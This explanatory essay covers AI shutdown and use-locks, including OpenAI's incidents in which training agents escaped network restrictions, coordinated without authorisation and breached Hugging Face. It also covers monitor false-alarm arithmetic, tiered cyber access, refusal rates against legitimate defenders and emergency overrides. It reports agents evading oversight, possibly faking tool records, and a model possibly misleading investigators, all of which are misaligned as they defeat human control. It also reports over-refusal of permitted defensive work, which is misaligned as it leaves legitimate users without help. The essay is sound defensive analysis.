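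Most of what outsiders know about the shutdown comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues' remit ended on 13 July and excluded the company's response. Casar asked for the logs, but OpenAI did not provide them.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

Under OpenAI's new rule, responders must pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. Previously, a run continued until someone made a case for stopping it.

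The 30 minutes cover only verification. OpenAI separately aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag the activity, so it could meet both targets and still let an agent run for an hour before the pause. Goryachev notes that OpenAI had published no figure for the time from alert to stopped agent. He advises companies to measure it in a real test of their own agents.

The responders on 27 June knew what the agents were doing and judged that it could continue, so a time limit for resolving doubt might not have helped. OpenAI's plan to define in advance which behaviours require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents, addresses this mistake more directly.

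The company also wants to automate some shutdown decisions. It told Casar and his Democratic colleague Doris Matsui that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). Casar's reply dates the letter 31 August, but his office said it went out on 2 September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). Goryachev quotes OpenAI's "end goal of having fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". The technical report describes a smaller step, under development, that would automatically end an evaluation if the people on call do not answer.

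OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying the records of the July incident. The system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This result is encouraging about detection, but OpenAI ran the test itself, on an incident it had already studied closely, and a replay cannot include the people who would have had to act on the alert.

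On 20 September, an agent in training reached a public chatbot despite the network restrictions. The monitor flagged it in about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the run stopped only after about two and a half hours, Mediafax reports. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the run should have stopped more than an hour and a half sooner. OpenAI found that when staff reviewed alerts of this kind and saw that an agent had failed to get the information it was looking for, they sometimes wrongly concluded that it had not got past the network restrictions at all. OpenAI revised its procedures again, and Control Room now lets a monitoring model order the stop itself.

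### What automatic triggers cost

The drawback of an automatic trigger is that it acts on every false alarm. Suppose a monitor watches 1,000,000 sessions, of which 10 are dangerous. It flags 90 per cent of the dangerous sessions and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. The trigger therefore halts 9 dangerous sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the halted sessions is dangerous.

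Dangerous sessions are so rare in this example that even a monitor with a tiny error rate on harmless sessions raises far more false alarms than true ones. At 30 minutes each, the 1,009 alerts would take people about 500 hours to check. If the million sessions are one day's traffic, that is full-time work for 63 people on eight-hour shifts.

The trigger stops 9 dangerous sessions but also halts 1,000 harmless ones, so it is worth having if letting a dangerous session run does more than about 111 times as much harm as interrupting a harmless one. That condition is easy to meet when the dangerous session might be an attack on a company and the harmless user is chatting and can start again, but harder to meet when the harmless session is running part of a hospital.

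The trigger also has to be narrow, because a service with a thousand false alarms a day would hardly ever be running if any one of them shut down the whole model. If each alarm halted only its own session, 999,000 of the harmless sessions would continue undisturbed. A provider could set alarms to work this way and require many related alarms, or a person's decision, before stopping the model for everyone.

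The same monitor would do much better in a test like ExploitGym. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If, for illustration, there were 20,000 agents and 700 of them attacked, the monitor would catch 630 attackers and wrongly halt about 19 other agents, so 97 per cent of its halts would be justified. Researchers could repeat the harmless runs it interrupted. Automatic shutdown is therefore much easier to defend for internal tests of dangerous abilities than for a public service, and the July incident began in one of those tests.

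A provider can reduce false alarms by adding a second check. If an independent monitor with the same error rates examined the 1,009 flagged sessions, it would confirm about 8 of the dangerous ones and only 1 harmless one. The combined system would catch 81 per cent of dangerous sessions instead of 90. According to Business Today, OpenAI's monitoring has several similar layers: probes look for patterns in the model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents read the full transcript. This calculation is too optimistic for such systems, because two monitors that read the same records can make the same mistake. An agent that successfully faked its tool records might get past both.

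### When "off" is not safe

Engineers use the term "safe state" for the condition a system should move to when something goes wrong. A circular saw's safe state is off, but a chemical plant often needs some equipment to keep running. If a reaction gives off heat, the safety system should cut the supply of raw material but keep the cooling water and the stirrer running, because the chemicals already in the tank go on reacting. A nuclear reactor still produces about 6 per cent of its full heat just after it shuts down. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck, but three of them melted down after the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling.

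The safety system in such a plant therefore carries out a sequence, and its designers have to know what each part does for the others. An AI service needs the same analysis when other things depend on it. Suppose an agent is moving a clinic's appointments to a new database and deletes each old record before it writes the new one. An operator who stops the agent between those two steps loses an appointment. To reach a safe state, the agent has to either finish moving the current record or restore the old one.

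But if the agent is malicious or out of control, letting it finish could do harm. The solution is to build the undo function into the database, so that an operator can cut the agent off at any moment and the database reverses the unfinished change without the agent's help. Without this, the operator has to either wait for the agent to finish or stop it immediately and risk leaving a change half made.

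OpenAI chose "off" as the safe state for research. If Control Room breaks down or an intruder interferes with it, every request to the models fails until the service recovers, The Insider reports. This arrangement already covered research on frontier models in November, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest of its research within days. The choice seems sensible because a false stop mostly wastes researchers' time and computing power. It would suit a public service less well, because some customers' safety may depend on the model.

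Shutting down too much can also hinder the response. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, most of which were extremely long, and said they could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI help. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. If OpenAI had stopped every copy of it on 20 July, it would have cut off its customers and deprived the investigators of their main tool. The investigators did worry about relying on the model, because it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

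OpenAI's response could be narrower. It blocked the ExploitGym test altogether and shut down the research model, and it reported no effect on customer data or product availability. Nobody outside the company depended on the test in which the dangerous agents were running, but the choice would have been harder if the incident had involved a widely used product.

### Fallbacks and restarting

A good fallback makes it easier to shut a model down, because the people who depend on it lose less. Depending on the job, the fallback might be an older version, a smaller model, another company's model, or staff who still know how to do the work by hand. Customers may need one suddenly, as when Anthropic shut down two models in June 2026 after a government order.

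When Hugging Face was attacked, the hosted models it tried first refused to analyse the attack, so its staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines. Hugging Face now advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. A company under attack does not have time to choose and test a substitute.

The substitute must also not share the fault that caused the shutdown. GPT-5.6 Sol would have been an obvious replacement for OpenAI's research model, since the two are of comparable scale, but some GPT-5.6 Sol agents had joined the attack too. OpenAI also stopped the models derived from the research model, presumably for this reason. A model from another company is less likely to have the same fault. But if a popular service closes, its customers may turn to the same few rivals at once, and those rivals may not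 have enough servers.

Restarting is a separate decision from shutting down, and OpenAI restarted too early in July. It was slower to restart after that. It paused some training for two weeks, and a significant number of research jobs remained paused in mid-August until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). After the September incident, it again paused training of its most capable models, then resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet. OpenAI will not resume training the model that had reached the chatbot.

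## Use-locks on hosted models

A developer that can shut down a hosted model can also block some uses of it and keep the rest available. OpenAI does this with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to receive that rating. The rating means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Ordinary customers can use Astra for programming, but OpenAI reserves the model's strongest hacking abilities for customers it has vetted.

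### One request, several layers

Suppose a security analyst at a hospital finds an unfamiliar program on a server. She asks Astra what the program does and which machines it contacts. She then asks for a working attack on the flaw it used to get in, so she can test the hospital's other servers for that flaw. A criminal who wanted to reuse the program might ask for the same things.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the layers of safeguards that would apply to her request. Their strictness depends on her account. Ordinary accounts get standard safeguards, accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk get stricter ones, and vetted customers can switch to looser ones.

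A fast classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) checks whether the conversation touches on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Her conversation does, so the classifier passes it to a slower model, which compares Astra's answer with a list of threats and blocks the answer if the risk is high. In some higher-risk uses, other classifiers monitor Astra's internal activity as it writes. If they detect a pattern that usually precedes harmful text, the system pauses the reply for a separate check.

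OpenAI has also trained Astra itself to refuse disallowed requests. For biology, it trains these refusals separately from the classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same request.

The last layer applies to accounts instead of single messages. If the analyst kept asking for attacks, OpenAI might review her account, suggest that she apply for vetted access, restrict what she can use or ban her. This layer is needed because a patient attacker can split a job into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several sessions or accounts.

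With an ordinary account, the analyst probably wouldn't get the attack, and even her request for an explanation might be refused. In spring 2026 the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had blocked a question about how a computer worm collected and sent out stolen data. The worm's targets included Claude Code. The refusal included a link to Anthropic's application form for security professionals.

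### One model under two names

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. The public version, Fable 5, has classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's. Anthropic explained at launch that when a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Mythos 5 has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and at first only members of Project Glasswing, a group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, could use it that way. Anthropic also planned a version for biologists without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones, so the company can lift each set of safeguards separately.

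A false alarm does less harm when the request is sent to a weaker model instead of being refused, because the user still gets an answer. Anthropic could therefore use very broad classifiers, and it chose to divert most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, so that it could release Fable 5 sooner. Diversion helps less when the weaker model has its own locks, as Opus 4.8 does. The hospital analyst's request could be diverted to Opus 4.8 and then blocked.

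Users also need to know when they have hit a lock. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes Anthropic's original plan, which was to make Fable 5 less useful for developing frontier AI models and not tell the user. Anthropic reversed this within 48 hours, after heavy criticism. A hidden lock is harder for an attacker to probe, but an honest user can't tell a deliberately weakened answer from the best the model can do, and so doesn't know to apply for access.

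By October, Anthropic had begun to base access mostly on the customer's tier instead of the model's name. Its *Cyber Verification Program* offers Mythos models in all three tiers, and a person with a paid subscription can apply for the lowest. Anthropic adjusts the model's safeguards for each tier.

### Why some locks need a second model

A developer can switch off a classifier for one customer because it is separate from the model it guards. Refusals learned in training are part of the weights, so they affect every customer who uses those weights.

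In August 2026, OpenAI tested how often its models completed requests for advanced attack techniques, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with its usual safeguards. Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, removed the outer safeguards, but the figure rose only to 2.0 per cent because the model itself still refused. OpenAI therefore trained a more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95.0 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

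For less extreme work, removing the outer safeguards is enough. The analyst wanted a proof-of-concept exploit, a small attack that shows a flaw is real. In tests of defensive tasks for Astra's system card, Daybreak Blue raised the share of these exploits that Astra completed from 2.4 to 92 per cent. Astra still completed only 3.5 per cent of the advanced requests. The lock can evidently allow one kind of work without allowing everything near it, although these are OpenAI's own tests.

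### Who gets access

| Tier | Who can apply | What it is meant to open | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Identity or business check; secure login |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Evidence of security work; staff background checks |
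| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, to test them | In-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Review by OpenAI; for individuals, an identity check and a hardware security key |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development and specialised cyber models | Separate approval and stronger verification |

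Anthropic prohibits some uses for all users, whatever their tier. These include extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage and election interference.

On 1 September, Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get Astra's strongest functions at first. OpenAI had promised to extend them to Daybreak Blue, but according to the company, in late November a Blue customer could use Astra with reduced refusals only inside an organisation that also had Red approval. Even with approval, an administrator has to enable reduced refusals for particular people or projects, and in OpenAI's programming app each user then has to turn on a switch that is off by default. These steps keep reduced refusals from applying to work that doesn't need them.

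OpenAI has both a defensive and a commercial reason to widen access. Cyber defenders need to find flaws before attackers do, and Fortune describes sales to these defenders as a revenue stream the company considers critical. The commercial motive is a reason to want outside tests of the vetting, though it doesn't make wider access wrong.

Both companies can take access away. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A customer can also lose access for using it to serve clients without approval. If an organisation exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose access until it is back under the limit. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to meet its new requirements, including the hardware key, or lose access.

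Relocking should be much easier for hosted models than it was for nuclear weapons, where a custodian who had learned the code still knew it afterwards. The customer never holds the weights, so the developer can refuse the next request. But the customer keeps whatever the model has already produced, such as a working exploit, which remains dangerous after the developer closes the account.

### Two kinds of error

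A use-lock can let a dangerous request through (a miss) or refuse a legitimate one (a false alarm). Neither error rate is very informative alone, because a lock could eliminate misses by refusing every request, or false alarms by refusing none.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, measured both for Astra. It sent the model, with safeguards on, some biology requests that it thought a model should refuse and others that it considered benign. It counted a reply as a refusal if the system blocked it or if a jury of AI models judged that it didn't really answer the question. OpenAI published the results in Astra's system card:

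| Model | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 17.1% | 4.7% |

Astra had about half as many misses as its predecessor, Sol, but nearly five times as many false alarms. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 biology requests are dangerous and that SecureBio's rates hold for all 10,000. Astra's safeguards would stop between one and two more dangerous requests than Sol's, and refuse about 370 more legitimate ones. This is probably a good trade if the dangerous requests are serious attempts to make a weapon, but not if most of them are idle questions. When SecureBio tested Sol, it noted that the answers a model gives instead of refusing can vary a lot in how risky they are.

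Astra did much better on OpenAI's own biology test. It responded safely to 99.8 per cent of the most severe requests and 97.0 per cent of the dual-use ones (those with both harmless and harmful applications), and it needlessly refused 2.2 per cent of benign ones. The prompts came from real use, from people trying to break the model and from synthetic data, and OpenAI tested the model without its outer safeguards. Adding safeguards shouldn't produce more misses, so SecureBio's higher miss rate is probably due to harder prompts or a stricter view of which requests are dangerous enough to refuse.

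OpenAI tested Astra without its classifiers on cybersecurity prompts that other AI models had written to trick earlier GPT models into helping. Astra refused 91.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 88.4 to 94.4), and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had just learned to recognise one attacker's style. But the comparison is unfair to Sol, because the attacking models had practised on older models. In normal use, the 8.5 per cent of prompts that got past Astra would also have had to get past the classifiers.

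Anthropic reports that an outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful cybersecurity requests, with and without 30 publicly known tricks for evading safeguards, and that the model complied with none. These were single messages, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who works towards a goal over a long conversation. Testers have bypassed safeguards on frontier models, and both companies expect that some bypasses will always exist. They aim to make a bypass slow and expensive enough that they can detect it before anyone uses it widely.

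False alarms are harder to measure outside a test, because nobody knows the intentions behind most requests. Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. That figure includes correct interventions and counts many sessions that had nothing to do with a locked subject, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. A security researcher who hit the locks constantly would barely affect the average. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from frontier models. Some refusals seem plainly mistaken. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes being blocked for prohibited cyber content after asking Claude Code about new configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer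 saves or shares code.

### Why identity matters

Better classifiers could fix Helton's problem, because the text of his question was harmless. But a criminal could send exactly the same words as the hospital analyst, so a classifier that checks only the text can't fix the analyst's problem.

Suppose 990 defenders and 10 criminals ask for the same exploit. The filter makes 990 false alarms if it refuses them all, or 10 misses if it answers them all. If the developer checks who they are, and approves 80 per cent of the defenders and, by mistake, one of the criminals, there are 198 false alarms and one miss. The numbers are invented, but no filter on the text alone could do as well on these requests.

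A lock can therefore block a particular group only if the developer can check which users belong to it. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality reliably, it could have met the June 2026 order by cutting off only foreign nationals, instead of closing both models to everyone.

Anthropic asks for more evidence at the higher tiers because knowing who someone is doesn't show what they intend to do. A small firm that tests clients' security can qualify for Red Team Access with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic takes some of this on trust, because applicants attest to their own security controls.

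A thief can also take over an approved account. The hardware keys make this harder, and so does Anthropic's rule that the digital keys programs use to reach its models must expire within seven days. When an approved company builds a product on the model, the model's developer knows the company but not the people using the product. OpenAI bars Daybreak customers from sharing their access with outsiders. Anthropic permits some services for clients after a separate review. In the simplest arrangement, the client receives only finished work and never prompts the model.

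Identity checks also have drawbacks. Anthropic's may collect a scan of a government ID, a photo or video and a template of the user's face, according to Techzine, and some people will refuse to provide these. Others will fail for reasons unrelated to their intentions. Anthropic also considers which country an organisation operates in, whether a government could compel it to share access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers, so an honest defender may be locked out because of their country. Successful applicants still have to wait. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, but in December Red Team decisions were taking longer.

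## Opening a use-lock in an emergency

Two weeks may be a reasonable time to vet a firm that tests other companies' security, but a company under attack may need an answer in minutes. An emergency override saves time by postponing or skipping some of the usual checks. Those checks help keep out impostors, so a faster override is also easier for an impostor to use.

Technology companies have faced this problem with personal data. Police normally need a court order or similar legal demand to get a user's details, but a company may hand them over at once if an officer reports that someone's life is in danger. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses and phone numbers the year before to hackers who sent forged emergency requests from hijacked police email accounts.

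Better identity checks might have stopped those hackers. These checks help less against a criminal who threatens a genuine customer's staff into requesting access, and not at all against an official who has real authority but misjudges the situation. An attacker who has taken over a hospital's account could also cause a real emergency at the hospital, wait for the developer to open the lock, and then use the unlocked model.

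### Unlocking a capability and restarting a system

An emergency override can unlock a capability or restore a stopped system, and the two decisions raise different concerns. Suppose a water company finds an intruder's program on the computers that run its pumps. Its security team wants a hosted model to analyze the program and write a working attack on the flaw it exploited, so the team can check the company's other sites. The model is running normally, and its developer has no particular reason to distrust it. The developer needs to know who is asking, whether the intrusion is real, and the least it can unlock to meet the need.

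Suppose a hospital uses a model to compile each patient's medicines and allergies from old records. The developer suspends the model because some copies have tampered with another customer's files. Confirming the hospital's identity is not enough to justify restarting the model, because the model itself is under suspicion. The developer first has to find out whether the same fault could harm patients, and whether the hospital can manage without the model for a while. If a government ordered the shutdown, the developer may not have the right to lift it alone.

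Managing without the locked AI system could also be dangerous. The Norwegian Centre for E-health Research points out that patients can be harmed when staff have no information about their medicines, allergies and treatment. It made this point in connection with a 2021 report on how well 17 hospitals had prepared for losing their clinical computer systems.

The developer can often restore only part of the system. It might run the model for this hospital only, on a separate server with no internet connection, and let it read records but not change them. These limits would contain a model that tampers with files. If the fault lay in the lists of medicines, they would not help, and the hospital would be better off using paper.

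### Defenders whom the safeguards refused

The clearest recorded case of safeguards obstructing people who were responding to an attack happened at Hugging Face in July 2026. Its staff were reconstructing what the agents had done during the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, which required sending a model large quantities of real attack commands and malicious code. Hosted models refused to help, so the staff turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2. It did in hours what would usually have taken days, and the attackers' data, including the credentials mentioned in it, stayed inside the company.

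People drew different lessons from this. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that defenders in the middle of an incident can't have tools that flag their accounts or refuse to examine malicious code. Delangue isn't neutral, because his business depends on open models. His company's written account was milder and described the episode as "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

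Sacks has a point when an unrestricted model is about as good as the locked one. Forlini cites a report that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so a lock on log analysis probably hindered defenders more than attackers. The argument is much weaker for a model whose hacking abilities go well beyond anything an attacker can download. Even for log analysis, the case shows only that the providers couldn't recognise a defender quickly, which is as much a reason to build an override as to remove the lock.

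OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) had already announced a pilot programme for approved defenders five months before the attack. Hugging Face's disclosure does not mention any such approval, and a company that has never applied can't complete ordinary vetting on the weekend of an intrusion.

Students met a similar problem in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where they protect live computer systems against professional hackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 of the students' requests to AI models. Every request was legitimate, yet the models refused or evaded 12.2 per cent of them. The rate was 43.8 per cent for system hardening (closing off weaknesses in a computer), 34.3 per cent for malware analysis and zero for log analysis. Hugging Face did have trouble with log analysis, presumably because its logs were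 full of working attack code and because providers had since added stricter safeguards.

The models refused students more often when the students said they had permission. They refused 21.8 per cent of requests that contained a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), and 11.6 per cent of the rest. When the researchers reworded the refused requests to remove the claim, the refusal rate for the first group fell to 13.7 per cent, so the claim itself seems to account for about four fifths of the gap. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024, and current models may respond differently.

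Training models to believe such claims would also help impostors, so the permission has to come from a verified account instead of the message. Mistaken refusals matter even more for automated defenders. Campbell and colleagues note that a person can rephrase a refused question, but they worry that an agent might fail silently and report that it had secured a computer when it hadn't.

### Break-glass access in hospitals

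Hospitals have used emergency overrides on patients' records for at least twenty years. They restrict access to protect privacy, but can't predict who will need which record. The thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* argues that medical care is too unpredictable for strict access rules, and that access to information matters more than privacy in a crisis.

The usual way to open a lock in an emergency is break-glass access, named after the glass over a fire alarm. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* defines it as an override with a mandatory justification, an automatic log and a later review. For example, a doctor who tries to open a restricted record sees a warning and types a reason. The system opens the record at once and logs her name, the time and what she read. Nobody else has to approve, so the method works even at night with an unconscious patient.

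*To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a policy of this kind that Vanderbilt University Medical Center introduced in 2018 for celebrities and other patients whose records might tempt curious staff. The pop-up automatically triggers a detailed audit, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Some hospitals also put the warning on the records of all their own employees. The American Medical Association objects in *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* that this takes up clinicians' time, and favours adding the warning only for employees who request it.

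An override can be limited in scope. HL7's technical standard *Electronic Health Record System Functional Model, Release 2.1.1* lists four possible scopes: a single entry such as one laboratory result, one patient, one login session covering several patients, or emergency access for every user at a site. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes a more precise method, in which the system would infer the type of emergency from the evidence, pick the smallest relevant set of records and issue a signed token that sets what the clinician may see and for how long. An AI developer could similarly limit an override to one project or one session.

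Hospital staff often use the override for routine work. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (2006) examined a hospital's access logs and concluded that staff used exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* reports that in Norway 12,298 staff, about 45 per cent of users, authorised themselves to open roughly half of 100,000 patient records. Their ordinary permissions may have been too narrow for their ordinary work, so these figures don't show that they were snooping.

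Australia's national health record system, My Health Record, allows patients to restrict access with a code. Clinicians may override the code to deal with a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety. The Australian National Audit Office's *Implementation of the My Health Record System* (2019) reports that monthly use of the override rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019. The patient had set a restriction in only 8.2 per cent of these cases, so most of the time there was nothing to override. The agency that runs the system asked for an explanation of each use. Some organisations never replied, and others gave answers that suggested a breach of the law, but the agency had reported none of these cases to the privacy regulator.

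By 2022 clinicians were using the override 6,557 times a year. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, surveyed 300 clinics and pharmacies that had used it that year, including some it chose because they seemed high-risk. Of the 222 that answered a question about their use, 145 said they hadn't used it. Fewer than 13 per cent of respondents reviewed their access logs. Of the 89 whose policies covered keeping records of emergency access, almost half didn't keep them. Just 14 respondents gave only unauthorised reasons for using the override, but organisations that don't know they used it can't reliably say why they did.

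Reviewing every use may also be too much work. Yan and colleagues' data from Vanderbilt contained more than 26,000 alerts among 10 million record accesses. Checking them all at 20 minutes each would take more than 8,600 hours, and most alerts in such systems are false alarms. Yan and colleagues therefore propose warning some users in real time that an audit may follow, and then auditing only a portion of the alerts.

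To see why this can work, suppose a nosy employee gains 1 unit of satisfaction from reading a record undetected and loses 9 if an auditor catches him. With a one-in-ten chance of an audit, his expected gain is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. Any higher chance should deter him if he believes the warning. The warning may also deter some honest staff, which Yan and colleagues count as a drawback.

Later review can deter an employee, who has a job to lose. A foreign criminal who tricks an AI developer into opening a lock may lose nothing even if an auditor discovers him the next day, and the developer can't take back the exploit he obtained. Instant access with later review should therefore be limited to people the developer already knows and to requests where a mistake would do little harm. Someone else should have to approve anything more dangerous before the lock opens.

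### Two people, or any three of five

Two-person control requires two authorised people to act before anything happens, as the launch keys for Minuteman missiles did. It prevents an impostor or a mistaken official from opening the lock alone, but the lock stays shut if either keyholder is absent. It also achieves little if the second person approves whatever the first wants, so each needs to look at the evidence separately.

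Under k-of-n control, any k of the n keyholders can open the lock together, for example any three of five. A hosted service can enforce this with a server that counts signed approvals and opens the lock when it has three. But someone who controls the server could change the rule. If the lock is encryption, for example on a stored copy of the weights, the developer can split the key so that reconstructing it takes at least three keyholders.

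In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), Adi Shamir described a way to split a secret among keyholders so that a set number of them can recover it together. If that number is three, the secret is the value at x = 0 of a curve of the form a + bx + cx², and each keyholder receives the curve's value at some other x. It takes three points to determine the curve, so any three keyholders can recover the secret.

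Take 6 as the secret and pick two more numbers at random, say 4 and 2, which gives f(x) = 6 + 4x + 2x². To keep the numbers small, divide each result by 13 and keep only the remainder:

- f(1) = 12
- f(2) = 22, which leaves 9
- f(3) = 36, which leaves 10
- f(4) = 54, which leaves 2
- f(5) = 76, which leaves 11

The five keyholders receive 12, 9, 10, 2 and 11, and whoever made these shares erases the curve. When keyholders 1, 2 and 3 need the secret, they calculate 3 × f(1) − 3 × f(2) + f(3), which equals f(0) for every curve of this form. They get 36 − 27 + 10 = 19, and subtracting 13 leaves 6. Other trios use different multipliers. Keyholders 2, 3 and 4 would use 6, −8 and 3, and get 54 − 80 + 6 = −20. Adding 13 twice gives 6 again.

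An attacker who has bribed keyholders 1 and 2 can work out that the secret is 36 − 27 + f(3), or 9 + f(3). But f(3) is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 12, so the secret is too, and he has learned nothing about it from his two shares. A real system replaces 13 with an enormous prime number, so he can't find the secret by guessing either.

The scheme protects the key only until its first use. Three keyholders combine their shares on one computer, which then has the whole key and could keep a copy. After each use, the developer should encrypt the file again with a new key, as the military had to change the code on a nuclear weapon once its custodian had learned it.

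The choice of k is a trade-off between being able to act in an emergency and preventing misuse. Suppose five keyholders are independent of one another. Each has a 0.9 probability of being reachable and a 0.05 probability of being compromised, meaning that an attacker has stolen their key or can trick or force them into approving.

| Approvals needed | Probability that enough keyholders are reachable | Probability that an attacker can get enough approvals |
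|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.99999 | 0.226 |
| Any two | 0.9995 | 0.023 |
| Any three | 0.991 | 0.0012 |
| Any four | 0.919 | 0.00003 |
| All five | 0.59 | 0.0000003 |

If any one keyholder suffices, the override is unavailable only when all five are unreachable, which has a probability of 0.1⁵. The attacker fails only when all five are sound, which has a probability of 0.95⁵, or 0.774. If any three suffice, the probability that the override is available is the sum of the probabilities that exactly three, four and five keyholders are reachable, which is 0.073 + 0.328 + 0.590 = 0.991.

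Requiring three of the five keyholders looks like a good choice on these numbers. Compared with letting any one keyholder act, it lowers availability by less than one percentage point and makes the attacker almost 200 times less likely to succeed. Requiring all five would leave the lock shut in about four emergencies out of ten.

But people who work together tend to be unavailable at the same time and to be fooled by the same lies. Suppose all five keyholders sign in through one company system, which has a 2 per cent chance of being down in an emergency, perhaps because the same attack caused both. Availability under the three-of-five rule then falls to 0.98 × 0.991, or about 0.97, so the override fails more than three times as often as before. If there is also a 1 per cent chance of a hoax that convinces all five, the attacker's chance of getting three approvals rises from 0.0012 to about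 0.011. Requiring all five approvals would barely help, because the attacker's chance would still be 0.01, about 30,000 times the figure in the table.

ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, had two such failures in 2020. At regular ceremonies it uses a cryptographic key that authenticates the top level of that system, and at least three of seven outside keyholders must take part. In February a faulty safe delayed the ceremony by several days, regardless of how many keyholders were present. In April the pandemic prevented travel, so some keyholders posted their physical keys to ICANN's staff and followed the ceremony by video. This kept the system running, but it gave the staff keys that outsiders are supposed to hold as a check on the staff's work.

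A developer can reduce these shared weaknesses by choosing keyholders in different organisations and time zones, giving them separate ways to sign in, and asking them to check different things. For example, if one keyholder phones the customer and another has an engineer examine the malicious program, a hoaxer has to fake both the customer's answer and the program.

### The case against master keys

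Cryptographers have argued about built-in overrides since 1993, when the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip for encrypting telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each keep half of a copy of that key. Investigators with legal authority could collect both halves and listen in. Storing copies of keys for this purpose is called key escrow, and Clipper combined it with a form of two-person control.

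In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed how a user could defeat the Clipper chip's key escrow. The chip attached to each call a block of data that investigators needed to recover the key, but only a 16-bit check confirmed that the block was genuine. A user could find a false block that passed the check after about 65,000 tries. The call would still be encrypted, but investigators couldn't use the block to recover the key. The chip found few buyers, and the government eventually gave up on it.

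After governments again asked for access to encrypted messages, fifteen cryptographers and security researchers, including Steven Bellovin, made a broader case against this in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). Well-designed systems destroy keys soon after using them, but giving investigators access means keeping the keys. The extra machinery makes a system more complicated and therefore more likely to have flaws, and a store of keys attracts thieves. In Greece, someone used the wiretapping functions of a mobile phone network to spy on the prime minister and about a hundred other people in 2004 and 2005. The researchers also asked how a company that gives access to one government could refuse the next.

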